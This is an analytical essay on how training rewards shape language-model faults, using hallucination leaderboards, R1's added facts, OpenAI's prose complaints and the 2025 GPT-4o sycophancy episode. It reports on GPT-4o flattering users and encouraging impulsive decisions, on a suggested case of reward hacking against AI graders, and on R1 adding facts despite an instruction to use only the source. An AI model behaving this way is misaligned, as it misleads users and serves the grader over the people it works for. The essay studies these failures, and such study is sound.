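Vectara, whose articles Yu and colleagues used to test HARPO's summaries, runs a public leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise. In late 2025, it replaced the original 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. About half are fairly simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as part of the reference manual for a processor. The articles are not public, so developers cannot train on them, but outsiders cannot check the results either.

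The test has three steps:

1. The model receives an article and a request for a concise, factual summary no longer than a fifth of the original. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge. It also supplies a sentence for the model to use if it cannot summarise the article.
2. Vectara's automatic detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1 according to how well the article supports it.
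3. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of such summaries among those the model wrote, and the answer rate is the share of articles it summarised.

Several leading reasoning models did badly at the relaunch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller and cheaper model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The test used so many articles that chance cannot explain a gap of ten points.

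One unsupported statement counts against a whole summary, so longer summaries are more likely to be counted as containing a hallucination. If every statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with three statements has a 3% chance of containing a hallucination, and one with 15 has a 14% chance. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean that each statement from Gemini 3 Pro is more likely to be unsupported. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries but does not adjust the hallucination rate for it.

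Nor does the rate take account of relevance or copying, so Flash-Lite may simply stay closer to the wording of its source.

Refusals can also hide errors. Vectara's main ranking includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles, but a model can still refuse up to 5%. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 13.6% of its summaries if it summarised every article. If it refuses 5% of the articles, and would have got all of those wrong, its measured rate falls to 9.1%.

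A stronger model can still summarise faithfully. DeepSeek's V3.2, which is newer and more capable than R1, had one of the lowest rates at the relaunch. The results predate the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern still holds. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, that benchmark appears to measure the model's misleading claims about its own abilities, not errors in summaries.

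To show that training for reasoning caused Gemini 3 Pro's errors, Google would have to publish results for versions of the model saved before and after that training. People would need to check summaries of similar length from each version. If the errors first appeared after the training, Google could repeat it with an added reward for faithful summaries. If the new model summarised faithfully and reasoned just as well, that would show that the original training had lacked a reward, not that the two goals conflict.

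### Extra facts in DeepSeek-R1's summaries

An earlier comparison is closer to such a test. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, from the same base model as its general-purpose model V3. On the leaderboard's original articles, HHEM flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also gives results from a method developed at Google that averages the verdicts of several language models. It includes a second comparison, between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its general-purpose model GPT-4o.

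| Detector | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99% | 4.37% | 1.49% | 1.00% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.99% | 3.09% | 1.39% | 0.90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.69% | 3.89% | 1.89% | 1.39% |

Every detector found more hallucinations in R1's summaries than in V3's, but the gap was 10.4 points with HHEM and only 1.1 to 1.4 points with the language models used as detectors. Which of OpenAI's two models looks worse depends on the detector. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge gave a later version of R1 a hallucination rate of 9.78%, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o.

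The detectors give different results largely because they count different things. For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged only one model's summary. As in FaithBench, they counted benign additions, which a reader would accept, separately.

| Model | Hallucinated summaries | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
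| R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more hallucinated summaries than V3 in this sample, and 26 of them were benign. In one case, the article named the hosts of *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary called it a South Korean television show, which is true but not stated in the article. R1 had broken an instruction to use only the source, though few readers would have been misled. Vectara suggests that R1 was "overhelping". A reward for informative answers could encourage this, but so could training examples whose summaries added background.

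Language models are poor at detecting such additions. When asked whether a summary contained hallucinations, they agreed with the five annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, while HHEM agreed on 88%. This probably explains why the gap between R1 and V3 almost disappears when language models judge the summaries.

HHEM was less reliable on V3's summaries, where it agreed with people 70% of the time. It had flagged exactly one summary in each pair, so the two agreement rates imply that it missed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries that people considered hallucinated. V3's true hallucination rate may therefore be well above 3.9%, although pairs chosen for disagreement are not typical of the whole collection.

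The published HHEM scores are also inconsistent. V3's summaries averaged 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so no more than about 2% of them could have scored below 0.5. Unless Vectara used a higher cut-off in that test, at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it ends its analysis of R1 by recommending HHEM over language-model judges. It therefore has an interest in showing that hallucinations are common and that HHEM finds them. The human check supports Vectara's conclusion that R1 added more unsupported material than V3, but not the impression that R1 made four times as many serious errors.

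Vectara also tested whether reasoning before answering caused R1's hallucinations. It gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article and asked for a summary. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. So reasoning about an article does not in itself lead to unsupported additions, at least in V3.

However, the training that taught R1 to reason may still have contributed to its errors, because it changed the parameters that R1 also uses to write summaries. Other developers' results suggest that such training need not do much harm. The hallucination rate measured by HHEM was only 0.5 points higher for the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash than for the ordinary version, but it was 13.1 points higher for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview than for Qwen2.5-32B.

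DeepSeek could trace the problem by publishing hallucination rates after each stage of R1's training, with benign additions counted separately. If the rate rose during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, that would suggest interference between tasks. If it rose when R1 learned from examples of general writing, the examples would be the more likely cause. A rise during training on human preferences would suggest that raters or a reward model favoured extra information.

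### Complaints about OpenAI's prose

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has agreed with the opposite complaint, that a model good at reasoning writes badly. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, he answered a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and had "limited bandwidth".

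Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) is only partly right to describe this as knowingly trading writing quality for technical gains. A company with limited staff and computing power has to choose what to work on, even if its model could learn to do everything well. Altman evidently did not think the goals were incompatible, because he also said that models designed for coding should write well.

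If OpenAI simply neglected writing, more training with a good writing reward should improve the prose without making the code worse. If the rewards for prose and code conflict, improving one should make the other worse, even with plenty of work on both.

Altman's explanation of neglect does not rule out interference. Heavy training on code could have made GPT-5.2's prose less varied, as it did for the small model in *Omni-Thinker*, and the neglect could simply be that nobody corrected the problem. In the *Omni-Thinker* experiment, adding creative writing to the training mix prevented this loss of variety.

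Some of the difference in prose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 may also come from GPT-4.5's size or its initial training text. GPT-4.5 was exceptionally large for its time, and OpenAI had promoted it for natural conversation and writing. Users may have compared the two models under different system prompts, or disliked the length of GPT-5.2's answers more than their prose.

Altman promised that later versions of GPT-5 would write better than GPT-4.5, and there is some evidence of improvement. According to EVY, a company that sells a writing assistant, GPT-5.5 ranked second on the EQ-Bench creative-writing leaderboard in April 2026, with a rating of 2024 against 2216 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the usual scale for such ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 would win about 75% of direct comparisons. But a language model judges the texts on EQ-Bench, and second place does not establish that GPT-5.5 writes better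 than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's later announcements focus on writing for work. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises clear, well-structured documents in the user's style and says it trained the model to leave out unnecessary context. The page's results tables cover nine areas, from computer use to abstract reasoning, but include no test of creative writing. The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, cover professional documents, computer use, coding and safety, but not prose.

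GPT-6.2 drew new complaints about its readability. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, summarises an essay by a developer known as Theo, who found Astra's explanations dense, overcomplicated and full of defensive phrases. Zhang's hands-on review, *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), praises Astra's 3D modelling and web design but finds its writing weak. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes a post from the launch in which Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

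If these complaints about readability are right, the models did not get better at coding in exchange, at least on the coding index that 虎嗅网 cites. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53, the same as its predecessor, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49, three points below GPT-6.1 Sol.

Mowshowitz suggests instead that Astra is good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly, even when the user wants something else, which would be reward hacking. Reward hacking of this kind could produce defensive phrases, since a grader that penalises overconfident claims may reward a text that hedges everything. This is speculative, because OpenAI has not published the rewards. Pressure to be brief might also make explanations dense. OpenAI reported that Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on one internal test of professional tasks.

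Early reviews may not describe the model the public received. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that testers complained of confusing responses, and that OpenAI believed some testers had missed last-minute improvements. People annoyed by a new model are also more likely to write about it, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how much the prose changed.

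OpenAI could resolve much of this by having readers compare texts by GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing which model wrote which. The models would need the same system prompt and similar length limits. Comparing versions of GPT-5.2 saved before and after its coding training would show whether the prose got worse at that stage or had never been good. To find out whether writing was merely neglected or there is a lasting conflict between coding and writing, OpenAI would also have to repeat the training with the same amount of work on code and more on writing.

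### Flattery after a new reward

OpenAI's account of an earlier episode gives much more information about the reward. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

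OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and introduced fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

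OpenAI has not published its formula, but a simple weighted sum can show how this might happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If feedback has more than about 29%, the flattering answer scores higher.

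Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose feedback has 20% of the weight, and another change in the update raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.6 to 0.7. Neither change alone would put that answer ahead, but with both it wins 0.74 to 0.72. This matches OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own.

The checks before release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward, so it was badly suited to finding a fault in that feedback. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results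 from users.

Of these cases, GPT-4o's is the best evidence that a change in rewards can make a released model worse, because the developer itself identified the change. The conflict was between pleasing users immediately and serving them well in ordinary conversation, not between summaries and stories. The case does not show that a single reward must fail, because a reward model that recognised flattery could have scored the candid answer higher, and the previous version of GPT-4o had evidently kept the problem tolerable.

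OpenAI also called its explanation an "early assessment". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, and it did not report how much each change contributed. To find out, it could train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes it named, including none of them, and measure sycophancy in each. If the user-feedback reward alone caused most of the increase, it would be the main fault. If the increase appeared only when changes were combined, OpenAI would have to test the balance of rewards again whenever it changed the data or the memory feature.
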